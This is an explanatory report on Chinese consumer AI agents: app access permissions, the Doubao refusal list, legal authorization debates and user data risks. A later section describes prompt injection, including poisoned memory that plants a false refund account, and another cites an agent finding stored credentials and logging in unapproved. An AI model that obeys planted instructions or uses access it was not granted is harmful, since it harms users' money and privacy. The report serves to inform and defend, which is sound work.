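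### Before Muse or after it?

LightVela came out before Muse. According to 雷科技, Tencent began a public beta in April 2026 and opened LightVela to all users at the end of September. Caixin gave the September date as the launch.

Tencent would have had to work quickly to release a beta in April, because Labuda dates the official release of Hermes to the same month. Labuda's own guide, dated 26 July, recommends LightVela. This also suggests that LightVela was released before September, although Tencent could have added the recommendation later.

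The original LightVela, from April, was less like Muse than the current version is. It mainly saved people from having to install Hermes. In the autumn Tencent let each user create several agents with separate memories, and in October it added a cloud computer. The original product can't have been a response to Muse, but some of the later additions may have been.

### What a developer trial means for other users

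On 11 October, Caixin still described LightVela as being in a developer trial, a release for people who build software or like testing it, and who can cope with faults and changes. A developer trial can be open to everyone, as LightVela's was by then, but the label is a warning to ordinary users that the product is unfinished. 雷科技's reviewer ran into the kind of problems the label implies.

The reviewer asked a LightVela agent to summarize three recent changes to the product from official documents, with sources. The agent produced a brief and a table in 1 minute 18 seconds, but it used a page from LightVela's international site and applied rules about WhatsApp to the Chinese service. It also wrongly stated that the Chinese site had no page on the subject. The links were genuine and official, so a user who checked only that they worked would have missed the mistake.

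In the second test, the agent had to open the update log in its cloud browser and send a screenshot of the November entry. After 1 minute 12 seconds, it reported a display fault. It then fetched the page's text by another method and sent the title and description instead, which was sensible but left the reviewer without the screenshot. In its documentation for the cloud computer, a beta feature, Tencent promises only that users can view the desktop and take control of it, so the agent may not be able to do everything there by itself.

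New LightVela users get one month free and 4,500 credits. A news digest would be a reasonable way to try it, because a bad one would do little harm. It would be unwise to rely on LightVela for the only reminder of a tax deadline.

### Why Tencent is closing QClaw

QClaw is an older assistant that Tencent will shut down at 00:00 on 24 December 2026. Tencent's PC Manager team built it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and began testing it in March. Users could message it on WeChat to have it organize files on a remote computer, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯QClaw宣布12月24日停运，即日起停止新用户注册* (2026). Tencent was still promoting it to individuals at a cloud conference on 5 June, according to IT168's *腾讯云首发效率智能体工具集* (2026).

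In July, the press reported that Tencent was moving QClaw's business and part of its team to the department responsible for WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent. Tencent announced QClaw's closure on 24 September and immediately ended new registrations, subscriptions and renewals. Existing customers can use QClaw until it closes, or apply for a refund on an unfinished subscription, according to 第一财经's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026).

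Tencent attributed QClaw's shutdown to a change in its business. A company representative said Tencent wanted to combine resources and provide a better agent service, 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营*. Tencent also built a tool for moving data to WorkBuddy and offered 1,000 credits to users who switched. It hasn't disclosed how many people used QClaw or how much QClaw cost to run.

Tencent sent QClaw's users to WorkBuddy, its office agent, although LightVela was opening to everyone at about the same time. LightVela also looks like a natural replacement for QClaw, since Hermes has a built-in command for importing settings, memories and skills from OpenClaw, though the command may not work with Tencent's modified version. The choice suggests that Tencent sees WorkBuddy as its main product for long computer tasks and LightVela as more of an experiment. Xiaowei is the obvious candidate for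 everyday errands, but Tencent has not publicly described this division.

Tencent's recent statements about WorkBuddy are mostly about its use by companies. In IT168's *腾讯王慧星：不绑定模型与工具，打造一个更开放的WorkBuddy生态* (2026), Wang Huixing, the chief technology officer of Tencent Cloud, argues that agents have already proved useful to individuals, but that businesses still need ways to connect them to internal systems, control their permissions and measure whether they are worth the money. Wang says WorkBuddy has completed 9 billion task requests and served half of China's 500 largest companies. WorkBuddy may also handle personal tasks that people used QClaw for, such as fetching a photo from a home computer, but Tencent is increasingly designing it for employers.

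## Getting permission to work inside other companies' apps

Most errands are completed in an app owned by another company, often a rival. Xiaowei could order a coffee through Meituan because Meituan already runs a mini program inside WeChat. To place the same order, a ByteDance assistant has to use Meituan's own app, and Meituan can block it, however good the assistant is.

ByteDance has run into this problem more publicly than anyone else, with its Doubao phone assistant. Unlike Xiaodou, the phone assistant is built into the phone's software and can operate other apps by tapping through them.

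### An assistant with the phone maker's permissions

ByteDance introduced the phone assistant in December 2025 as a technical preview on the Nubia M153, a prototype phone made by ZTE. The preview was meant for people in the industry, but tens of thousands of the phones sold, according to *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车* (2026) in the business magazine 中国企业家.

An ordinary Android app can't read another app's screen or press its buttons. The main exception is the accessibility service, which exists to help people with disabilities and which the owner has to switch on. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) explains that tools using this service have to occupy the foreground, so the owner can't do anything else on the phone while they run. The Doubao assistant can read screens and tap in the background because ZTE gave it permissions that ZTE holds as the phone's maker.

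A Chongqing newspaper's *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025) describes how the assistant, when asked to find the best price, opened one shopping app after another, as a person would, and ordered from the cheapest. It could also book flights and reply to WeChat messages.

ZTE could give ByteDance access to the phone, but it had no authority over the apps on it. Within days, owners reported that WeChat was showing warnings and logging them out. Taobao, the second-hand market Xianyu and the ticketing site Damai had login faults, repeated checks that the user was human, or crashes. Alipay also showed prompts. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the trouble to simulated taps, which set off the apps' security controls. Cheating software and account thieves also simulate taps, and the controls exist to catch them.

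Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) reported that on 5 December the Doubao team announced it was restricting the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. 中国企业家 writes that 90% of the most-used apps nevertheless came to support the assistant. The magazine is friendly to Doubao and gives no source for the figure, and some of those apps may simply not have blocked the assistant.

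### Asking first, with silence as consent

The consumer version came out on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan (about $850). Phone control is still in beta. ByteDance published a set of rules for it, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), that lets developers declare what the assistant may do in their apps.

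A developer can forbid everything, or only certain pages or actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. When the assistant requests an action, a policy module on the phone checks which agent made the request, the phone's basic security rules, the app's declaration and the user's authorization. The phone enforces the decision at the points where software takes screenshots or enters taps, so blocking an action doesn't depend only on the model following instructions. It also records each request, the rule that applied and the result.

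For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose developers had agreed. The restriction also covered the older M153. Its owners had bought the phone for the assistant, but the assistant's supplier had now stopped it from ordering their takeaways and taxis.

On 14 October Doubao reversed the default and began opening the remaining apps in stages, according to risk, unless their developers had refused. Developers can still refuse at any time. 东方财富网's *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026) reports that Doubao promises to respond within three working days and updates its list of refusals every Wednesday.

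Commentators compare SAEP with robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. 华龙网's *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026), which carries a report by state broadcaster CCTV, quotes Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on the advantages. Security systems often mistake an authorized assistant for malware, and a common declaration format spares companies thousands of separate negotiations. It also means disputes arise before anyone has locked a user out.

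The comparison is limited because search engines competed to send visitors to websites, while a phone assistant may keep users away from an app's home page and advertising. ByteDance also wrote the rules for its own product and decided to treat a developer's silence as consent, even though a small developer may never have read the email.

### The 155 refusals

By the evening of 14 October, 155 apps had refused.

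| Owner or group | Apps refusing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and associates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and associates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Amap, Qwen |
| Kuaishou and associates | 14 | Apps of the short-video company that competes with Douyin |
| Meituan and associates | 11 | Apps of the food-delivery company |
| Ezviz and associates | 7 | Apps of the home-camera maker |
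| Listed individually | 34 | Pinduoduo, Didi, Xiaohongshu, Kimi, DeepSeek |

Two large banks, ICBC and China Merchants Bank, also refused, as did the three state telecom operators. The shopping company JD, the video services iQiyi and Bilibili, the main carmakers' apps and most of the big state banks did not refuse, but their absence from the list doesn't mean they have agreed to anything.

极客公园 suggests that companies refuse when they depend on people visiting their home pages and spending time there, and hold back when they mainly want orders. This fits JD fairly well, but not iQiyi or Bilibili, which depend on viewing time. Rivalry in AI probably explains part of the pattern, since Tencent, Alibaba, Kimi and DeepSeek all offer their own assistants, but it can't explain the telecom operators, so the companies on the list had different reasons.

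The refusals affect ordinary errands such as booking a car to the office, which is harder because the ride-hailing company Didi and Alibaba's Amap have both refused permission. 新京报's *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (2026) notes buyers' complaints that many everyday apps didn't work with the phone.

App owners can refuse screen operation and still deal with ByteDance. Xiaodou, for instance, has an Amap plug-in. In June, *智能体第一案，判了什么* (浪潮不癫, 2026), a column on 钛媒体, reported that ByteDance was negotiating with app owners one at a time and might already have a deal with Alibaba for rides, takeaways and tickets. If that deal exists, it doesn't cover tapping through Alibaba's apps.

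A refusal can also affect people who never use phone control. On 24 September, Tencent's game Honor of Kings began logging out players on the NaviX Ultra, and it briefly banned some of them for using "third-party auxiliary tools". Doubao apologized the next day but said its assistant hadn't interacted with the game. According to 极客公园, reporters got the same result with phone control switched off. The game seems to have reacted to the phone itself, so players could avoid the problem only by using a different phone.

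### WeChat's narrow opening and Alibaba's offer to phone makers

In June 2026, Tencent was opening WeChat to the built-in assistants of Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, Chang reported, citing an account in the Chinese press. Users could tell their phones to send a WeChat message or start a voice or video call. Honor had already released the feature on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, so what was new was the number of Chinese phone makers involved and Tencent's willingness to work with them.

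The arrangement covers very little. It doesn't let Yoyo search old chats, open a mini program or make payments. But the permission is clear, because Tencent decides which functions to offer and the assistant doesn't have to navigate the app's screens.

Alibaba offers phone makers a package of models and ready-made agents to build into their handsets, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*. Honor adopted it first, for the Magic9 series and a device called the Robot Phone. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen AI Phone Solution With Honor as First Adopter* (2026) reports that the two companies are adapting the models for abilities that include seeing what is on the screen and operating it. Alibaba says it will not make phones itself. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that manufacturers need to keep control of user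 data and of how the phone behaves.

Honor's agreement with Alibaba covers what the agent may do with the phone, but the companies that run WeChat and Meituan still decide what it may do in those apps. Alibaba is helping Honor build screen operation while keeping 23 of its own and its associates' apps closed to ByteDance's version. The refusal list names only the two Nubia phones, so an app on it has not necessarily refused Honor.

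| | Doubao phone assistant | Phone assistants in WeChat | Qwen Intelligence on Honor phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | ZTE for the phone; each app's owner by agreeing or by not refusing | Tencent | Honor for the phone; other apps' owners decide for themselves |
| What the assistant may do | Read, tap and type in apps that are open to it | Send messages and start calls | Operate screens and call tools, within limits that Honor and Alibaba work out |
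| Who can withdraw access | The app's owner, ByteDance or the user | Tencent, the phone maker or the user | Honor, an app that blocks it or the user |

For WeChat and Honor, the last row is an inference from who controls the software.

Google is working on a more general version of WeChat's approach. Android Developers' *AppFunctions 概览* describes a system in which apps register functions, such as creating a task, with Android, and assistants with a special permission can find and call them. The system requires Android 16 or later. In May 2026, its connection to Google's assistant, Gemini, was still in private preview. The app's developer decides which functions to offer, so a shop that dislikes price comparison can leave that function out.

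### Whose permission counts

The central dispute among Chinese lawyers is whether an agent needs permission from the platform (the company that runs the app) as well as from the user. They call this issue "dual authorization".

The case for the user's permission alone runs roughly as follows:

1. A user may search, order and send messages in their own account.
2. People may generally have someone else do what they are entitled to do. Under China's Civil Code, what an agent does within its authority counts as the act of the person it represents.
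3. Software that follows a user's instructions is a helper of this kind, or simply a tool, so its taps are the user's taps.
4. The user's permission is therefore enough.

第一财经's essay *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find a morning flight from Beijing to Hangzhou and book a window seat. If the agent also needs the platform's permission, then without it the agent would be breaking the law by tapping a button the traveller could lawfully tap by hand. The essay adds that an agent company can't realistically ask thousands of app owners, some of them competitors, for permission in advance.

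The platforms' case starts from the system rather than the account:

1. The company that runs a system may set terms for using it, and those terms usually forbid automated access except through an official interface.
2. Automated access creates dangers that ordinary use doesn't, because it can be very fast, very frequent and hard to distinguish from an attack.
3. When something goes wrong, the platform has to deal with the consequences, and the data may concern other people as well as the user.
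4. The platform may therefore insist on giving its own permission.

The user's case is weakest at its second and third steps. Some entitlements are personal. A gym member, for example, can't send a friend in their place. An agent also chooses how to do a task, and 张 (2026) argues in *亚马逊赢得法院禁令*, on 虎嗅, that users of highly autonomous agents often know only the task's purpose and can't foresee how the agent will carry it out or where it will end. Telling an agent to "sort out my refund" is therefore weaker consent than approving a particular tap.

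The platforms' concerns about fraud and overload justify precautions, but they don't obviously justify refusing an agent that is only looking up the price of a mouse. Load does matter when agents run all day. A person might check a refrigerator's price once a day, while an agent checking every ten minutes would do so 144 times. Platforms could solve that by limiting the number of checks, without banning agents.

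The other reason is money, which companies mention less often. In 宁 (2026), *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, two lawyers at a Fudan University seminar say that commercial interest is the real motive for blocking agents and that security is often the public explanation. A commercial motive isn't necessarily bad, since advertising pays for many free apps and an agent that goes straight to the order page doesn't look at advertisements. In SMU's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall*, Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, suggests that apps could charge for access through an interface or share revenue with agents. Either would address the commercial objection more directly than calling it a security problem.

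### A transfer, a price and a message

The platform's case is strongest for bank transfers. The money may be impossible to recover, the bank has to know that its customer approved the payment, and 极客公园 notes that the industry has no settled rule on whether the AI company, the app or the user pays for a theft or a mistake. Even the speakers at the Fudan seminar, who mostly favoured the user, accepted an additional safeguard for payments. One lawyer, Chi Cheng, proposed that agents handle routine work, such as looking things up and booking tickets, while users personally carry out or separately confirm anything that disposes of assets.

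This still doesn't require a complete ban. An agent could fill in the recipient and the amount, and the bank could ask the customer to check both and enter a password. It is harder to decide which actions should need the user's confirmation. A legal scholar from Renmin University suggested treating an agent's statements as the user's own except where major personal or property interests are at stake. Li Shigang of Fudan replied that people have very different ideas of "major", and that a vague exception would make ordinary transactions uncertain.

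Price comparison is the opposite case because nothing leaves the account, the user could do the same by hand, and a mistake does little harm as long as the agent stops before buying. Qu Ran, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a consumer's right to choose includes comparing and selecting, so a shop shouldn't take away a tool for doing this just because it uses AI. The platform can still object to server load and lost advertising, but neither seems enough to justify a complete refusal.

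The platforms have still refused, which may make the assistant's price comparisons misleading. A Doubao phone can't operate Taobao or Pinduoduo. It can operate Douyin's shop, which ByteDance owns, and potentially JD. "The cheapest I found" would then mean the cheapest among the shops that allow the assistant access, one of which belongs to the assistant's maker. An honest answer would list the shops the assistant couldn't check.

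A message to a friend falls in between. The user is entitled to send one, but a hijacked agent could ask every contact for money in the user's name, so WeChat has reason to care which software is sending it. Reading messages is more sensitive than sending them, because a group chat includes messages from people who haven't authorized the agent to read them. WeChat's arrangement with the phone makers deals with much of this by allowing only messages and calls. It also shows that Tencent objects to an agent sending messages for its user only when Tencent doesn't control the route.

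### What the courts have decided

Chinese courts once applied what lawyers called "triple authorization" to data moving between companies. The user had to agree, then the platform, then the user again. 张 adds that more recent decisions have left room for users to move their own data when this doesn't harm the platform. According to the 第一财经 essay, such rulings settled particular disputes, and courts relied on a general clause because no specific statute existed.

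Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, is more specific. It forbids a business to use improper means, such as fraud, coercion or getting round technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The essay welcomes the clause because it prohibits certain conduct without requiring the platform's permission in advance. But if a platform puts up a technical barrier, an agent that gets round it may be breaking the law, whatever its user wants. In practice the clause could give platforms much of the veto that the essay opposes.

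On 30 April 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court issued an order against the publisher of an open-source agent that used Android's accessibility service to tap, swipe and type in the plaintiff's app. According to 浪潮不癫, the court ordered the defendant to stop offering the agent for download, stop evading the platform's protections, and delete its tutorials and data. The court did not accept the agent's open-source, non-profit status as an excuse. MLex's *China court orders halt to AI agent in landmark unfair competition case* (2026) confirms that the court held a public hearing before issuing the order.

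The order is a temporary injunction against one program and leaves the final judgment open, so 浪潮不癫 goes too far in reading it as a clear red line in favour of dual authorization. The order also concerned software that evaded protections, so an assistant that stays out of apps whose owners refuse it, as Doubao now promises to do, is in a different position.

China's Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) published nine model cases on 9 September. Two are also relevant, although neither involves a personal agent. In one, a company sold food-delivery riders a device that automatically refreshed the order page and grabbed jobs much faster than a rider could by hand. A Guangzhou court awarded the platform's operators 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026). The court found that the device harmed other riders, merchants and customers as well as the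 platform.

The riders chose to use the device, but their consent didn't make it lawful. The case therefore counts against agents that beat other people to something scarce. An agent that books a badminton court the instant it becomes free is more like the riders' device than an agent that orders coffee is, because ordering a coffee doesn't stop someone else from getting one.

The other case concerned a browser whose reading mode rebuilt the pages of a fiction site. It removed the site's login, payment and subscription buttons, and added the browser company's own AI reading assistant and promotions for its paid membership. The browser also inserted links to pirated copies. The court awarded 1.1 million yuan and distinguished this from making a page easier to read. An agent that read out a shop's prices would probably face less legal risk than one that used the shop's pages to sell its developer's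 own goods.

On 4 August 2026 a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that had kept the AI company Perplexity's shopping assistant out of Amazon, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. 科技日报's *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令* (2026) stresses that this depended heavily on the assistant's design. The assistant ran in the browser on the user's machine and sent screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers returned instructions but never contacted Amazon. This reasoning fits an assistant on a phone better than one on a cloud computer, which connects from the agent company's data centre. The case continues, and the ruling doesn't bind Chinese courts.

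### Competition law and missing standards

A company that blocks a rival's agent could face a competition claim of its own. Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, argues that some very large platforms resemble essential facilities, which competitors can't do without. If such a platform is dominant and blocks agents without good reason, it may be abusing its position under the Anti-Monopoly Law. Zhai also thinks the ban on "malicious incompatibility" in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law could apply.

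Proving dominance is difficult in China, as the lawyer Jiang Guoqiang pointed out at the same seminar. Jiang prefers the European approach, which places duties on designated large platforms without requiring a new argument about market power in each case. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp, after finding that Meta's proposed fees amounted to a ban. A Chinese claimant would also have to explain why it needs access through screen operation if the platform offers a reasonable interface.

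Chinese regulators have so far set general aims. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued guidance that calls for managing agents' permissions and controlling their behaviour. In June the market regulator held a press conference on standards for connecting agents, and the financial regulator published guidance on the safe use of AI in banking and insurance, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

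A useful standard would have to let an app recognize which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. Candidates for parts of this include A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and MCP, which Anthropic promotes for connecting models to tools. 中国企业家 reports that companies haven't yet agreed on how these should work together or how agents should establish trust. SAEP covers the app's side of the permission, but only for Doubao's assistant. If every phone maker published its own version, a developer would have to refuse each one separately.

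Fang Yu, of the Internet Society of China's committee on data security, recommends using official guidance, model cases and self-regulation until the industry broadly agrees, and only then writing detailed rules. For now, people who want a Doubao phone to do a task in an app can look up that app on Wednesday's list.

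## What the user hands over: data, accounts and authority to act

Once an app's owner allows an agent to use the app, the user decides what the agent may do there, often in a single sentence. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (王零壹, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a flight to Shanghai next week on a budget of 5,000 yuan (about $710). The agent has to read the calendar, confirm who is travelling, compare fares, submit an order and call a payment tool. It may later have to change the ticket or claim a refund, and it is unclear from the request whether the traveller has agreed to that.

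### Four levels of permission

An agent can read data, draft something, act after the user confirms, or act without asking again. At each further level, the user has less chance to catch a mistake before it affects somebody else.

| Level | What can go wrong | Qwen Go | Xiaodou | Xiaowei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The wrong people see the data, or the agent draws a false conclusion | Searches past orders | Reads Feishu files, text messages and health data | Summarizes the open chat |
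| Drafting | The user overlooks an error | Builds a sign-up page | Fills a table with Douyin videos | Prepares an order up to the payment page |
| Acting after confirmation | The user approves a mistake | Phones a restaurant | Orders cat food | Sends a red packet |
| Acting without asking again | Nobody checks in time | Settled the flight claim, as far as the accounts show | Sends a file at a set time | Sets a ticket reminder |

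The examples of Xiaodou ordering cat food and sending a file at a set time come from ByteDance's launch video, not from independent tests. In the file example, the user gives approval too early, agreeing to send something before Xiaodou picks the particular file. It would be better for Xiaodou to ask the user to confirm the file and the recipients just before sending.

Permission to read is the mildest level of access in most errands, but it can do the most lasting harm. A user can return the wrong cat food but can't make a colleague forget a leaked message. Permissions are also riskier in combination, since an agent can leak private messages only if it can both read them and send messages.

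王零壹 describes systems that record who gave an authorization, its budget and when it expires. For the Shanghai trip, the record could allow the agent to buy one ticket for up to 5,000 yuan until Friday. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second should never receive more authority than the first had. Users can write similar limits into a request, but the model may overlook them. A spending cap in the payment app is safer because the app enforces it whatever the agent does.

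### What the companies keep

Xiaodou can draw on what a person told Doubao long before Xiaodou existed, as a reviewer found after logging in with an old Doubao account. Doubao's earlier privacy terms therefore still matter. Open Terms Archive's *Doubao starts tracking users behavioral data* reports that the chatbot began collecting clicks, searches, browsing and sharing, along with information from partners, to personalize its recommendations, though users could opt out. Hu's *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (2024) reports that three months later, in March 2024, Doubao added the content of conversations and search text. Doubao promised to keep personal information only for "the period necessary to provide Doubao services", and required children under 14 to have a guardian's consent.

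That promise gives no number of days. A company could consider a call recording necessary until the restaurant booking is over, or until the last date anyone might complain about it. Xiaodou's terms may differ from these older ones.

For the three assistants, launch reports and tests give a fair picture of what a user can see and control.

| | Qwen Go | Xiaodou | Xiaowei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it can use | Past orders, and data from Alibaba's apps that the user authorizes | Whatever the user connects, including files, Douyin history, text messages and health data | The open chat on request, and details such as coupons in a mini program |
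| Where it uses a login | On a machine in the cloud, as in the flight claim | In connected accounts, such as Feishu | Inside WeChat, where the user is already logged in |
| What the user can check | Actions on screen, and a report after each call | Recordings and transcripts of calls, a memory page and a task page | The conversation, and the order page in the mini program |
| How the user can limit it | Step in or stop the task | Refuse a connector, correct a memory, pause a task | Refuse a mini program's privacy terms, or leave an order unpaid |

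The tests show much less about how long the companies keep this data and whether they train models on it. Users can look for both in the privacy policy before connecting anything sensitive. A clear policy would say how long call recordings are kept and how to refuse training without losing the service. 科技狐 found that Xiaodou places calls from its own side, not through the phone's dialler, so the phone's call history probably won't help users find a call, and clearing it wouldn't delete the recording.

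The policy should also name the company responsible, which may be one the user has never heard of. In March 2025, users of Tongyi, Qwen's predecessor, contracted with 上海智信普惠科技有限公司, according to the *通义用户服务协议* (2025). Xiaodou's App Store listing also gives a developer name that includes neither "ByteDance" nor "Doubao".

Withdrawing access can take several steps. Disconnecting Feishu should stop an agent from reading new files, but facts it has already copied into memory may remain until the user deletes them. A cloud browser may also stay logged in to a shop after the user removes the assistant from the phone. The surest way to end that session is to log out every device in the shop's account settings. Tables and summaries the agent has made will still exist, including any it has sent to other people.

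爱范儿's essay on memory describes a proposal that would make it easier to leave an assistant. Each person would keep their data and preferences in a private "pod", and an agent would get access to a single fact, such as that the user doesn't eat nuts, only for the length of an errand. The companies have little reason to adopt this, because memory appeals to them as a way to lock users in. An agent could also keep a copy of what it had read, so the user would still depend on the company's promise to delete it.

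### Mistakes a user might not see

A wrong purchase is the easiest failure to notice. It leaves an order, a charge and usually a parcel, and the payment app's notifications will show it even if the agent reports success. Small repeated charges are easier to miss, so it helps to read the monthly bill when an agent can buy things.

A promise made in the user's name may not result in an immediate charge. An agent could agree to a cancellation fee while booking a table, or tell a landlord that the tenant will be home on Thursday. The user would find out when the restaurant asked for the money or the landlord turned up. The promise would be recorded in the chat or call transcript, but few people will read that after an errand that seems to have gone well. 凤凰网科技's reviewer imagined an agent asking ten restaurants about free tables so that a customer could choose one. If the agent reserved the tables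 instead, nine restaurants would be waiting for guests who never came.

Exposure of other people's messages is even harder to detect. Someone who connects text messages, contacts and call history to Xiaodou also hands over information about everyone who appears in them. If the agent later repeats a friend's secret, the friend will probably notice before the user does. Xiaowei AI Social creates a similar risk because a user who sees only the proposed dinner date can't tell what the assistant disclosed to arrange it.

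An agent may also give itself more authority than the user intended. People's Daily Online's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Industrial Internet included this in a list of ten risks from agents on 6 November 2026. The academy describes an agent that finds credentials with higher privileges and uses them to continue a task without asking. For example, an agent asked to sort receipts might find the password to a shop account in a nearby file and log in to fetch a missing receipt. Because nobody approved the login, it wouldn't appear in a list of approved actions, but the user might notice an unfamiliar device in the shop's login history.

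### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can cause any of these failures. The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page or message as parts of one input, and it cannot always tell which parts carry the user's authority. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions where the agent is likely to read them. Even a request to summarize unread messages can trigger an attack.

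郑's *字节Seed单设安全部门* lists web pages, documents and emails as places where malicious instructions can reach a model. It also cites the security organization OWASP, whose late-2025 list of the main risks for agents includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and permissions, and poisoned memory. Poisoned memory is a particular problem for a personal agent because a false "fact" that it stores, such as a new account for refunds, could affect every later refund claim, while a false instruction on one page normally affects only one errand.

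Even a good defence leaves some risk if an agent reads a lot. If a defence resists 99% of attempts and meets 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At 99.9% resistance, the chance falls to about 2%. These rates are hypothetical, and the independence assumption is generous because an attacker can reuse wording that works.

Relying only on the model's judgement is therefore unwise. 王零壹 recommends a separate control layer that checks the agent's identity and the risk before each use of a tool, and blocks dangerous actions, delays them or refers them to the user. Meta's Sentinel does a similar job for Muse. Such a layer can stop an agent from opening a banking app during a restaurant search, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in an action the user has allowed, such as an email with the wrong recipient or content.

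Users should be suspicious when an agent does something unrelated to the request, asks for a verification code that the task shouldn't need, or changes where money is going. They should stop the task and check the account directly rather than rely on the agent's explanation, which may be false if the agent has followed a planted instruction.

### ByteDance's new safety department

In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed laboratory, which develops the models used in Doubao, created a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin heads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed. According to *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (吕, 2026), the Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team moved into the new department. "Alignment" means keeping a model's behaviour consistent with people's intentions and with safety limits. "Preparedness" means getting ready for the risks of more capable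 models, including the risk that they help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

ByteDance Seed's safety and alignment department will write rules for models' behaviour, test and train models, build protective systems and monitor risks. It also plans to work publicly with outside researchers and evaluators, according to an internal email reported by 杨 (2026) in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*. 杨 describes Seed as the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a separate department for this work. Most Chinese model teams had left the work to their companies' general compliance systems.

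郑 points out that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in decisions to release a model, or whether it can demand more tests or suspend a feature. 郑 compares this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties specific protections to specific levels of capability. Without a similar link, Seed's staff could find a serious fault in an agent and have no power to delay its release.

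The announcement contains duties and plans but no test results. Someone deciding whether to connect an email account would benefit most from knowing how often planted text changes the agent's behaviour, how often the agent exceeds its authority, and whether the tests covered the finished product with its connectors. Phone benchmarks such as MobileWorld measure completed tasks, so a model could do very well on them and still obey a planted instruction.

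### The Chinese rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law applies to the data an agent reads. Consent is the first legal ground Article 13 lists for using personal information, and others include necessity for a contract. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, and people can withdraw it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but it can give the person a right to have the data deleted.

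The law is stricter about sensitive information, which includes health, financial accounts, a person's movements and any data about a child under 14. A company must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need to use this information and, where it relies on consent, must get separate consent for it. A single general "agree" button should therefore not be enough to connect health data to Xiaodou.

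The 第一财经 essay on authorization warns that a broad permission given once may not match a later task. For example, the reviewer had connected the Feishu account that Xiaodou checked in the background, but whether that included consent to a routine search through project files depends on what the permission page explained. Those files also contain other people's information. The law exempts individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs, which probably covers someone rereading a friend's texts, but the exemption doesn't obviously extend to the company whose agent reads them.

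China's labelling rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, require providers to put noticeable labels on many kinds of AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to add a hidden label to the file's metadata. People who publish such content online must declare that it is AI-generated. Xiaodou goes further than labelling by announcing at the start of its calls that AI generates the content and that it is recording. It is less clear how the rules apply when an agent sends a private typed message to customer service, since the user isn't publishing anything.

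The main official document on agents is the joint guidance that three government bodies issued in May 2026. According to 郑, it gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision themselves, and forbids agents from exceeding their authorization. In a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese policy, the guidance also calls for tools that detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. It supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport, but its examples do not include shopping.

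Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document "guidelines". The guidelines set out what regulators expect of companies, but a user who lost money would more likely base a claim on the Civil Code.

More specific measures followed in the autumn. In September, version 3.0 of the national AI safety governance framework treated agents as a separate category of risk, covering them from design through memory and tool use to shutdown. In November, People's Daily Online reported that the industry ministry had added preinstalled agents to the approval system for devices used on telecom networks. This should affect phones sold with a built-in assistant, but it probably does not cover Xiaodou or Qwen Go when a user downloads the app.

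Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Douyin were among 20 organizations that launched a self-regulation pact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The pact covers both trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them. It is voluntary, so it relies on its members to comply.

### When an agent accepts a bad settlement

Suppose an airline's policy entitles a passenger to 300 yuan for a delay. The passenger tells an AI agent to sort out the compensation. Customer service offers 100 yuan to close the claim, the agent accepts, and the passenger learns a week later that they were entitled to 300.

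The airline will argue that the passenger has settled. The agent can't be a party because Chinese law doesn't treat software as a person. The 第一财经 essay draws an analogy with the Civil Code's rules on representatives, under which the settlement would be the passenger's own act if the agent had authority to make it. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system also binds the party using the system.

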